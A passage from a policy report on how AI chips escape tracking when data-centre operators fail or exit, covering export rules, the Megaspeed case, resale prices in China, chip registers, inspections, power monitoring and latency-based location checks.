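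Listed companies can also put chips into subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended listings to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule that November after US-China trade talks, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended, so anyone selling chips to a listed company's subsidiary has to check whether it still applies. If it does, the subsidiary is not automatically listed, but its owner is still a reason to ask more questions.

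### Duties on developers

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, on the "provider". This is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

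A company that buys 10,000 H100s from a failed developer does not take on any of these duties, even though the chips could perform 10^25 operations in about a month. This estimate assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The company becomes a provider only if it puts a model of its own on the market.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets large developers and does not cover companies merely because they hold chips.

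What happens to these duties depends on how the developer leaves:

- In a merger, the surviving company normally takes over the developer's obligations.
- If the developer dissolves, regulators can usually still pursue it for past violations while it winds up its affairs. A Delaware company remains open to lawsuits for three years. But there may be nobody left to update its documentation or report a new incident, even if other people are still running copies of its model.
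- If the developer sells a model, an EU buyer that markets it under its own name would probably become the provider. California's definition depends on who trained the model, so a buyer that only runs it may not count as a developer.
- A California developer in decline can also lose its extra duties while it is still operating, if its revenue falls to $500 million or less.

A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 made the buyer of a frontier model responsible as its developer if the buyer acquired all the rights to the model and the seller kept none. The state later reworked the law to follow California's more closely, so the clause is more useful as an example of how to write such a rule than as a guide to current duties.

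Under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which do not apply yet, each member state must decide how a provider's documentation will remain available to the authorities if the provider goes bankrupt. The Act has no equivalent clause for general-purpose models. A liquidator could therefore lose the records of how a developer trained such a model by selling its servers and letting its cloud storage contract lapse, and no buyer would have a duty to keep them.

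### Duties on the site

Site duties are more likely to survive an owner's exit because the next operator needs the same power, water and generators. In the United States, a data centre's larger generators often need an air-pollution permit. The permitting authority can usually transfer it if the old and new operators agree in writing on the date responsibility passes. A lender that takes over a site and keeps the generators running has to comply with the permit too.

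Some site rules also require reports. In the EU, a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment has to report its energy and water use every year. Fifty H100 servers, or 400 chips, are enough to reach that level. A new operator has to continue the reports, but the reports do not include the number of accelerators. Officials could therefore see that a site was using less power without knowing whether its chips were gone or idle.

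Malaysia plans to go further with a new law that, Johari said, would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of US export-controlled AI chips they import. The government expects to put its data-centre bill before parliament in 2027. If the final law covers only imports, an operator that buys used chips from a failed data centre in Malaysia would not have to disclose them.

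### Resale inside the United States

No US federal rule appears to require anyone to report the resale of accelerators within the country. The export rules define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, which excludes a sale from Texas to Ohio. The monthly reports cover only the five countries. According to National Law Review, the November rule also does not cover computing power rented from a data centre in the United States, even to a Chinese company. By the same logic, a Chinese group's American subsidiary could generally buy used H100s from a Texas liquidator and run them in Texas without an export licence.

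The US government once planned to collect some of this information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. BIS proposed a rule in 2024 but never completed it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule would not have covered a bankrupt neocloud's sale of a few thousand chips. The proposed Chip Security Act is aimed at chips that leave the country.

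Some resales create records for other reasons. A company that buys assets worth more than about $130 million may have to notify the antitrust agencies, which keep the filing confidential and use it to judge the effect on competition. A bankrupt company has to tell the court what it sold, but not what the buyer does with it afterward.

Sellers still have one important duty, which is not to complete a sale if they know the buyer intends to export the chips illegally. They should ask questions if a buyer pays in cash and won't name a data centre. But a seller who asks, gets a plausible answer and completes the sale doesn't have to report anything. If the buyer later ships the chips abroad and files a truthful export declaration, that may be the government's first record of the chips since they were new.

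## How chips drop out of view after an exit

Most AI chips start out well documented. Nvidia knows which company bought them, and the firm that built them into servers knows where it delivered them. A later owner may know only who sold it the chips and who bought them next, and often doesn't have to report either sale to anyone.

Reporters recently had to reconstruct such a chain for one rack in Shanghai. The rack, an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, contains 72 Blackwell chips, which have never been legal to ship to China without a US licence. A Chinese company offered it as collateral for a loan, and the loan documents from November 2026 included its serial number, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Straits Times. Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server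 builder, had made the rack. Gigabyte would not tell Bloomberg who had bought it.

Three days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer it had supplied in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that the rack was a sample unit and that Gigabyte said it had export permits and a signed agreement barring resale to restricted destinations. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. There is therefore no public account of where the rack went between its supply to the Malaysian customer and its appearance in a Chinese loan file about a year later.

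Bloomberg also found that another company had listed 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site, but that company's documents gave no serial numbers to enter into the database. Second-hand equipment would be even harder to trace. If the Malaysian customer had gone bankrupt and a liquidator had sold the rack, Gigabyte's records would lead to a company that no longer existed.

### What each party can still see

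| Party | What it can see | When it loses sight of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its own customer, paid software licences, some repair requests | When the holder stops asking for support |
| Server builder | Serial numbers, buyer, delivery address, warranty claims | After delivery, unless a server comes back for repair |
| Customs | The declared contents, value, sender and recipient | Once the goods have crossed the border |
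| Data-centre landlord | The tenant, its power use, equipment entering and leaving | When the tenant moves out |
| Lender or lessor | A list of the equipment, sometimes with serial numbers | When the borrower repays or the lender sells |
| Export authority | Licence applications, required reports, results of its own checks | After the last transaction that someone had to report |

Nvidia's best chance of hearing about a chip again is probably when it needs repair. But Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. This policy makes diverted systems less useful, but it also gives their holders a reason never to contact Nvidia. An honest second owner may not get in touch either, because the warranty may have expired and Nvidia's basic software is free to download.

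Sales figures are a poor guide to where chips are. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there, because many companies handle their invoices in Singapore. Gao and Hawkins (2025), in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, reported that Singapore's authorities were investigating whether Dell and Supermicro servers shipped to Malaysia contained Nvidia chips barred from China.

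Customs officers depend on what the sender declares. Bloomberg found a customs record of an $11 million shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025 that listed the goods as storage equipment but used the product code for computing servers. Each unit was priced at $264,108, which is too much for storage equipment but in the range of servers with Nvidia's older Hopper chips. These details are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the record doesn't show which chips, if any, were inside.

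According to Fortune (2025), Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the US wanted his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips. Even perfect monitoring of these shipments would miss a later sale between two data centres in Johor.

A data center landlord knows how much power a tenant has rented, but that is only a rough guide to which chips the tenant has and how many. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts with H100s and 14 with B200s, so 18 megawatts could run 14,400 H100s or about 10,300 B200s. The hall could also be half empty, in which case the tenant would have fewer chips.

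Loan inventories are often the most useful records, because lenders want to identify their collateral. The Straits Times article on Gigabyte says Reuters used Chinese central bank records to identify up to $270 million of AI equipment that companies linked to one businesswoman had used to raise money. US lenders may have equally detailed lists, but they keep them private. After a loan ends, the lender has no reason to update its list.

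Someone with all these records could follow most chips, but companies keep their customer lists confidential, and governments usually have to ask for them. The US Commerce Department requested Nvidia's sales records for one suspect customer in May 2025, after an inquiry that began in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. On 30 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister was still urging Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers, The Rakyat Post reports.

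The records are also hard to match because Nvidia counts chips, the server builder counts servers or racks, customs logs the value of a shipment, and the landlord measures megawatts. An exit can end several of these records at once, because the next holder may have a different landlord and lender and no contact with the server builder.

### Megaspeed's purchases

Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud, is losing the places where it kept its chips. It started as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese games company. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed passed in November 2023 to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, now Megaspeed's chief executive, and that Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days later. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had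 imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. It had not explained where the money came from.

The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024 and that Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) reports that BIS carried out a shipment check at Megaspeed that month. Shipping records seen by Reuters show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, partly from a Gigabyte unit, so Nvidia's decision apparently did not cut off every source.

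In December 2025, Bloomberg reported a mismatch between the chips Megaspeed had imported and the data centres available to house them. The research institute Epoch AI describes the reported gap at the Malaysian data centres as tens of thousands of chips. Nvidia said it had inspected the sites several times and that all the chips were there. Bloomberg had no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

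By a rough calculation, running all 136,000 chips would take about 200 megawatts if half needed as much power as H100s and half as much as B200s. The two Malaysian landlords that have since dropped Megaspeed had set aside a total of 86 megawatts for it. The gap explains why people asked questions, but it does not establish that any chips are missing. Megaspeed also rented space in Indonesia and may have had other sites, and some chips could have been in storage.

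Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 after a request from the FBI. An unnamed Indonesian official told The Straits Times that they found no Nvidia chips, only server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it then went to China. This is the most serious public claim about where the chips are, and it comes from one anonymous source. It is unclear where the police found the racks, because the newspaper mentions searches of both the unit's Jakarta office and its facilities at an industrial estate outside the city, where it rents data-centre space.

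### Megaspeed loses its landlords

In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, told its lenders, without giving a reason, that the cloud company Zenlayer had replaced Megaspeed at its Malaysian site. Zenlayer took over all 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

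This had been Megaspeed's largest site by far, and Nvidia had seen a vast number of its servers there a few months earlier. Zenlayer may have taken over the servers along with the space, or Megaspeed may have moved them. Bridge, Bain and Zenlayer declined to comment, and Megaspeed did not respond.

On 23 November, Washington time, the US put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. A listing on that basis doesn't require proof of diversion. A week earlier, NDTV noted that there had been no public finding that Megaspeed broke the rules.

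The next day another landlord, DayOne, began telling its lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's listed Malaysian subsidiary. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts, and DayOne said the relationship would end within 90 days, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. If the period started on 24 November, it will end on 22 February 2027.

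Press accounts do not give the number of chips Speedmatrix has at DayOne's site or identify their owner. Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the six related firms on the Entity List, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, so Megaspeed may not be the only company with a claim on the chips. The chips could stay where they are under a new tenant, be sold or leave the country, though many of these transfers would need a US licence. Moving them to another Malaysian data centre will be difficult because, as *DayOne Reportedly Cut Ties With Speedmatrix* reports, Malaysia's investment agency will advise data centres not to host the listed firms.

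Megaspeed said on 12 November that a US law firm would make a comprehensive inventory of its chips. A list of serial numbers and locations could settle much of the dispute between Nvidia and Bloomberg, but only if someone independent of Megaspeed and its lawyers checked it.

The Shanghai rack has not settled the question either. The company that pledged the rack says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, and Alice Huang has ties to companies that invested in the site. But Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site.

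### The price gap

In late 2025 an eight-chip B300 server cost about 4 million yuan (a little under $600,000) in China and about $500,000 in the United States. By April 2026 it cost about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States, The Standard reports. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* cites a later Financial Times report that the Chinese price had passed 8 million yuan. In the most recent quotes, sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server that cost $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation.

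The mark-up grew from less than 20% to around 450% in about a year. Reuters' sources attributed the earlier rise to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese technology companies. The latest jump followed the November US rule and reports that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries.

The $3 million advertised for Nvidia's restricted servers in China is an asking price, and there is little evidence of how many sell for that much. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns that nobody had independently verified the online offers and that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers. One Shenzhen seller told the Washington Post that he got his cards from Hong Kong, but apparently did not know where they came from before that.

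Even at half the quoted price, the gap would matter in a forced sale. Suppose a liquidator has 100 B300 servers worth $55 million to lawful buyers. Someone who could sell them in China for $1.5 million each would take in $150 million, and could outbid every lawful buyer. Auctions normally go to the highest bidder, so a liquidator should be suspicious of an offer well above the price of new servers. However, the published quotes are mostly for B300s, so they are little help in estimating the profit from diverting the older chips that a failed neocloud is more likely to own.

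### Servers advertised to Russian buyers

WireScreen, a firm that researches Chinese companies, found a reseller offering B300s from Malaysia to customers in Russia. The reseller, Foshan Runli Technology, advertised one server in September 2026 and 80 more on 12 October, all supposedly in Malaysia, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. Eighty servers would contain 640 chips, nearly three times the number of B300s that a data centre can make available to restricted companies without a licence under the November rule.

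WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips. Trade data shows that Runli had sent semiconductors and servers to Russian companies over the previous three years, including a defence supplier that the EU has since sanctioned, but the data does not include the processors' manufacturers. Runli may never have had the 80 servers, since a reseller can advertise equipment it hopes to find later. Runli advertised them five weeks before the November rule, so the servers, if they existed, were not part of the sell-off that followed the rule.

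### How many chips are diverted

Counts based on documents are small. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched South-East Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found, in about six months of Chinese government procurement records, that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. C4ADS says this is almost certainly an undercount because it includes only chips the documents named explicitly.

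Estimates that also draw on interviews are much larger. In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had been shipped to China in about three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. The newspaper used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals. An eight-chip B200 server sold for $420,000 to $490,000 in China at the time, so $1 billion would buy between 16,000 and 19,000 chips.

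US prosecutors allege that a single scheme involved $2.5 billion of servers. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Supermicro, with routing the company's servers to China through a sham company in South-East Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty.

A much-cited June 2025 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. If the Financial Times figure held for a year, it would come to roughly 70,000 chips, which is within that range. The range is so wide that smuggling could be either a nuisance or a major source of China's computing power. Adding the estimates together would not help, because they may count some of the same servers.

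### First sales and exits

The cases with good evidence began with the sale of new equipment. The Supermicro case involved servers the company had just built, and Gigabyte's rack was a sample for its first customer. The Wire China (2026) examined a US-based smuggling network that the Justice Department investigated in Operation Gatekeeper, announced in December 2025. That network also got its chips from regular suppliers. None of these cases started with a bankruptcy, a repossession or a data centre's old stock.

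In other cases nobody has said where the chips came from. The Romanian article *Cipuri de peste 12 milioane de dolari, confiscate pe un aeroport* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs seized 30 servers worth about $12.1 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, in their fifth such case of 2026. Officials did not identify the chips' maker or final destination either. The servers could have been new or used.

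Chinese demand for used A100s and H100s surged in 2025. This is the closest thing to evidence that chips are diverted after an exit, since every used chip has had an earlier holder. But some of those chips may have been in China since before the US restricted them, and nobody has publicly traced a batch back to a failed or departing company abroad.

Megaspeed's alleged diversion came before its exit, because US investigators suspected the company more than a year before Bridge replaced it. If chips from DayOne's site turned up in China next year, they would probably be the first well-documented example of diversion after an exit.

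The lack of examples is weak evidence that such diversion is rare. Few large holders of AI chips have failed so far, and most chips sold since 2024 are still with their first owners. Investigators also tend to start from the sales records of Nvidia and the server builders, which lead them to the first buyer. A smuggler who can get new servers has little reason to wait for a bankruptcy, but one trader quoted by Hindustan Times expected the current supply to run out within two or three months. If Nvidia keeps shipments to South-East Asia on hold, used and repossessed servers will make up a larger share of the servers for sale there.

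## Registers, inspections and location checks

The hypothetical neocloud ran 10,000 chips but owned only 1,000 of them. A government that wanted to find all 10,000 a year after the bankruptcy could consult a chip register (a record of who holds each chip and where), send inspectors, and use location checks, which are technical tests that narrow down where a chip is. All three are easiest while a cooperative company is running the chips, and there may be no such company after an exit.

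Researchers first developed these ideas for other purposes. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for governments to verify limits on the training of large AI models. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, developers keep evidence of how they trained it, and inspectors compare the two for a sample of chips. The scheme fails if someone can build up a large stock of chips that the inspectors don't know about, so Shavit also wants governments to track chips from the factory through each change of owner. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposes a register of exported chips, combined with random inspections, for the narrower purpose of enforcing US export controls.

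Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, apply similar methods to treaties between governments. They would first locate the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring factories, and then keep track of them. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because such sites may be hard to find and partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

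Scher and Thiergart assume the opponent is a well-resourced government that wants to cheat. A bankruptcy trustee usually has nothing to hide, and the greater danger is that nobody keeps the records up to date. Simple methods may therefore be more useful when an owner leaves the market than under a treaty.

### What a register would record

A register that listed only the company running the site would assign all 10,000 chips to the bankrupt neocloud, and would be wrong about the owner of 9,000. To be useful after an exit, it would need roughly these fields:

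| Field | Use at an exit |
|---|---|
| Serial number and model | Matches a chip in a warehouse to its earlier record and gives its TPP |
| Legal owner | Separates the failed company's chips from those of vehicles, lessors and customers |
| Holder and site | Tells inspectors where to go and who can let them in |
| Ultimate parents of the owner and holder | Reveals a change of control when only shares change hands |
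| Lender with a claim | Identifies a likely next holder |
| Largest users | Helps apply rules on remote access |
| Status | Separates chips in use from those in storage, in transit, under repair or scrapped |
| Last confirmation | Gives the date of the latest check and who made it |

The last field may matter most after a bankruptcy, because an entry that an inspector confirmed last month is much better evidence than one the company filed two years ago.

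Information about users is the hardest to keep current, because tenants can change every week. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long. But each company has only its own records, and a liquidator may have no reason to pay to store them.

### Recording a transfer

A sale would go through four steps:

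1. The seller declares the serial numbers, the buyer, the new site and the date.
2. The buyer reads the serial numbers on arrival and confirms which chips it has received.
3. The authority that runs the register updates the entries, and the buyer becomes responsible for the chips.
4. If the two lists differ, the authority investigates.

Suppose a trustee declares 1,000 chips and the buyer confirms 960. The other 40 may have broken down and been thrown away, been stored in another warehouse, or been sold before the trustee arrived.

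Breakdowns alone could produce many such gaps. Meta's Llama 3 training run had chip faults at an annualized rate of about 9%. If a quarter of such faults destroyed the chip, a site with 10,000 chips would lose about 225 a year, slightly more than the 223 B300s needed to exceed the threshold in the November export rule. The authority would therefore need evidence that a chip had been scrapped, such as a receipt from a recycler or the manufacturer.

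The procedure fails if there is no seller to make the first declaration. In a US bankruptcy, the company or the trustee can make it. But after a quiet closure like Genesis Cloud's, or once a trustee has abandoned the chips, there may be nobody left to do so. In that case, a legal duty to file a final inventory would not help.

The authority could instead accept reports from others who have some reason to cooperate, such as lenders and lessors who want to prove their claims, or a landlord who wants the racks out of the building. A buyer could also register chips without the seller's declaration, which would prompt the authority to check where they came from. Entries could expire if nobody confirmed them for, say, six months. The authority would then know that it had lost track of the chips, though not where they had gone.

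### Chips sold before the register began

Millions of chips would already be in use before any new register began. Nvidia and the server builders could supply their sales records, but these mostly identify only the first buyer, as Gigabyte's did for the Shanghai rack.

A government could require every holder to declare its chips by a certain date. Large operators would probably comply, since they have asset lists and a lot to lose. Small firms and brokers might not hear about the requirement or might ignore it. The government could instead register an old chip when its holder next offers it for sale, sends it for repair or uses it as collateral. This costs less but misses chips that stay where they are.

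Chips sold before the register began would make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing power. If the total doubled every year, they would account for half of it after one year and an eighth after three. But owners who leave the market mostly release old chips. Philpot expects chips bought today to reach the used market between 2028 and 2030, so a register that began in 2028 and covered only new chips would miss most of the used chips sold in those years.

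### Inspections

An inspector with a reliable list doesn't need to see every chip on it. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing and the inspector checks n chips at random, the probability of finding at least one absence is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chips is missing, a random check will find its chip in place with probability 1 − f, and n checks will all do so with probability (1 − f)^n. If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

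| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed to detect a given share of missing chips hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so sampling works well for large holders. Small losses take more checks to find. If 223 B300s were missing from a fleet of 100,000, an inspector would need about 1,340 checks to have a 95% chance of noticing.

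The formula assumes that chips go missing independently, but people usually remove whole servers. An inspector who opens eight random servers and finds all 64 chips has made only eight independent checks. If 5% of the servers are gone, eight checks will detect that any are missing only 34% of the time. The inspector should sample 59 servers instead of 59 chips.

A random national sample would also be unlikely to detect chips missing from a single failed company. If the company had 1,000 of a country's million chips and lost them all, 59 checks across the country would have a 6% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. Inspectors would do better to draw a separate sample for each company that is closing.

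Out-of-date records cause the opposite problem by raising false alarms. Suppose 2% of the entries are wrong for innocent reasons, such as a repair that nobody reported. A sample of 59 entries will find at least one chip missing 70% of the time, even if nobody has diverted any chips. After a bankruptcy, the share of wrong entries would probably be higher, and inspectors could spend most of their time on paperwork errors.

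Scher and Thiergart think governments could start physical inspections immediately, because inspectors need only access, a way to count chips, and security cameras to confirm that declared chips stay in the building. At a failed company, the landlord or trustee would have to let inspectors in, and someone would have to keep the cameras running. Inspectors should arrive before the power goes off, because after that someone may have to open the servers and read the serial numbers by hand.

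Who counts the chips also matters. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive said the company had counted every one of its chips at Megaspeed's sites, but Nvidia had sold Megaspeed the chips and had its own reputation to protect. A count by an authority would be more credible, though BIS may not have enough staff to do it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

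### Power meters and satellite images

Some evidence comes from the building itself, so it remains available after the company leaves the market. Utilities already meter power, and Ansari rates power monitoring as ready to use for rough detection of large clusters. Remote infrared images can also reveal a data centre by its heat. Satellite photographs show construction, substations and cooling equipment, and Epoch AI uses them to estimate the capacity of the largest AI sites.

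If a site's power use fell from ten megawatts to one after a bankruptcy, officials would know that most of the servers had stopped, but not whether the chips were still in the racks. If it stayed at ten megawatts, the servers would probably still be running, perhaps for a new tenant.

According to Ansari, power use also cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training this way.

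Smaller clusters are harder to spot. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to figures Ansari cites. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about as much as 15 H100 servers use. If 200 small server rooms shared 10,000 H100s, each room would draw about 60 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket. Facility monitoring can therefore show that a large cluster has been broken up, but not where its chips went.

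Malaysia's planned disclosure law would let officials compare a site's power use with its declared chip imports. Suppose an operator declares that it imported 8,000 H100s. Installed in 1,000 servers, they would draw about ten megawatts before cooling. If the site uses only four megawatts, officials could ask whether many of the chips are idle or have been moved elsewhere. If it uses 20, the operator has other equipment, possibly including used chips that it bought inside Malaysia. Either figure would give inspectors a reason to visit, though neither would prove anything.

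### How a location check works

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets the reply four milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. In glass fibre, light covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometres, but the 600-kilometre limit holds for any route.

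In a typical design, the server sends a new random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, and returns the signed number. The server measures the delay and uses the matching public key to confirm which chip replied. Several servers in different places can repeat the test, and the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

Delays make the result less precise. If the chip takes ten milliseconds to sign the number and the server cannot safely subtract that time, the upper limit on the chip's distance grows by 1,500 kilometres. A slow reply also doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because the network may just be busy. The test can confirm that a chip is near a server, but it can't locate a missing chip.

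This is good enough to rule out some countries. Johor is more than 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. If a chip replies to a server in Johor within 12 milliseconds, it is within 1,800 kilometres of that server, so it can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Ruling out China is much harder for chips in northern Vietnam. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond.

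Many exits would not change the result of a location check. If a failed operator's chips pass to a rival across the street, the measured timing stays almost the same, even though the sale may need a US licence. Moving them from Johor to Singapore, about 25 kilometres away, would be just as hard to detect. A government that relied on location checks would still need a register to know who had the chips.

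The private key has to stay inside the chip, where neither the old holder nor the new one can copy it. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. The manufacturer or an authority has to keep the list of public keys, and the list must outlast any one customer.

The servers should belong to someone other than the company being checked. A neocloud that ran its own could easily report false results, and the tests would stop if it shut down. A chip maker could run them, but it also wants to keep its customers, and some governments would object to a US company monitoring their data centres. An authority could run the servers itself or audit the chip maker's. Location checks are easiest when one company designs, owns and operates the chips. Alphabet, Google's parent, already tracks the location of its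 TPUs, according to two Reuters sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

### When the chips stop answering

Chips in a working data centre should respond to nearly every location check. If a thousand stop responding at once, something has failed or someone has turned them off or moved them. At a bankrupt company, it is normal for chips not to respond, because the network provider may have cut off the connection, the landlord may have turned off the power, or the chips may be in boxes awaiting sale.

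A cluster's silence is much weaker evidence of diversion when its owner is bankrupt, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 5% of clusters are diverted and that all of those stop responding. Among working companies, suppose 2% of undiverted clusters also stop responding in a given month. A silent cluster then has a 72% chance of having been diverted (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02)). If 60% of undiverted clusters go silent among bankrupt companies, the chance falls to 8%.

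When chips stop responding to location checks, officials can learn more from other evidence, such as the site's power use. If the site is still using ten megawatts, somebody has probably disconnected or replaced the checking software. If the power is off, the chips may still be in the racks or may have been moved, and officials can find out only by visiting or by checking the landlord's exit log. Checks could also resume when a buyer restarts the chips, provided the buyer has to enrol them.

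### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia's tracking service, Fleet Intelligence, began as a tool for managing data centres. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers could install to monitor their chips' use, configuration and errors. It became generally available in May 2026. In November, cloud companies in South-East Asia reportedly had to join if they wanted official partner status, which brings better access to new chips. On 30 November, Nvidia said that all neoclouds outside the United States that rent out its chips must use the service, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026).

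The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's technical description, the agent sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service, which lists the chips by site. The agent cannot change how the server is set up. On newer chips, the service also checks daily that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software. The chip signs its measurements with a certificate stored on the device, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values.

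This identity check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. The service does not support the A100 at all. Many of the chips most likely to come out of a failed neocloud in the next two years therefore get weaker tracking or none.

Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's software uses network delays to estimate where chips are, and that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date for the new requirement nor the exact method for verifying location in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery but has not disclosed penalties for companies that fail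 to comply.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the roughly 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported. The new requirement should increase that number quickly, but it doesn't cover neoclouds in the United States or holders that aren't neoclouds, such as lenders, brokers and warehouses.

An exit could also end the tracking. The agent runs on the server's ordinary software, so wiping the storage drives before a sale, as a careful seller should, would normally delete it. The next holder would have to reinstall it and enrol the chips. The service is free, but a buyer that is not a neocloud would not be obliged to use it. Nvidia's main leverage over neoclouds is the supply of new chips, which a company in liquidation no longer needs.

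Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software also cannot disable a chip that turns up in the wrong country. Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling while operators could decline to use it. The November requirement partly answers this objection, but only for companies that still want to do business with Nvidia.

### The Chip Security Act

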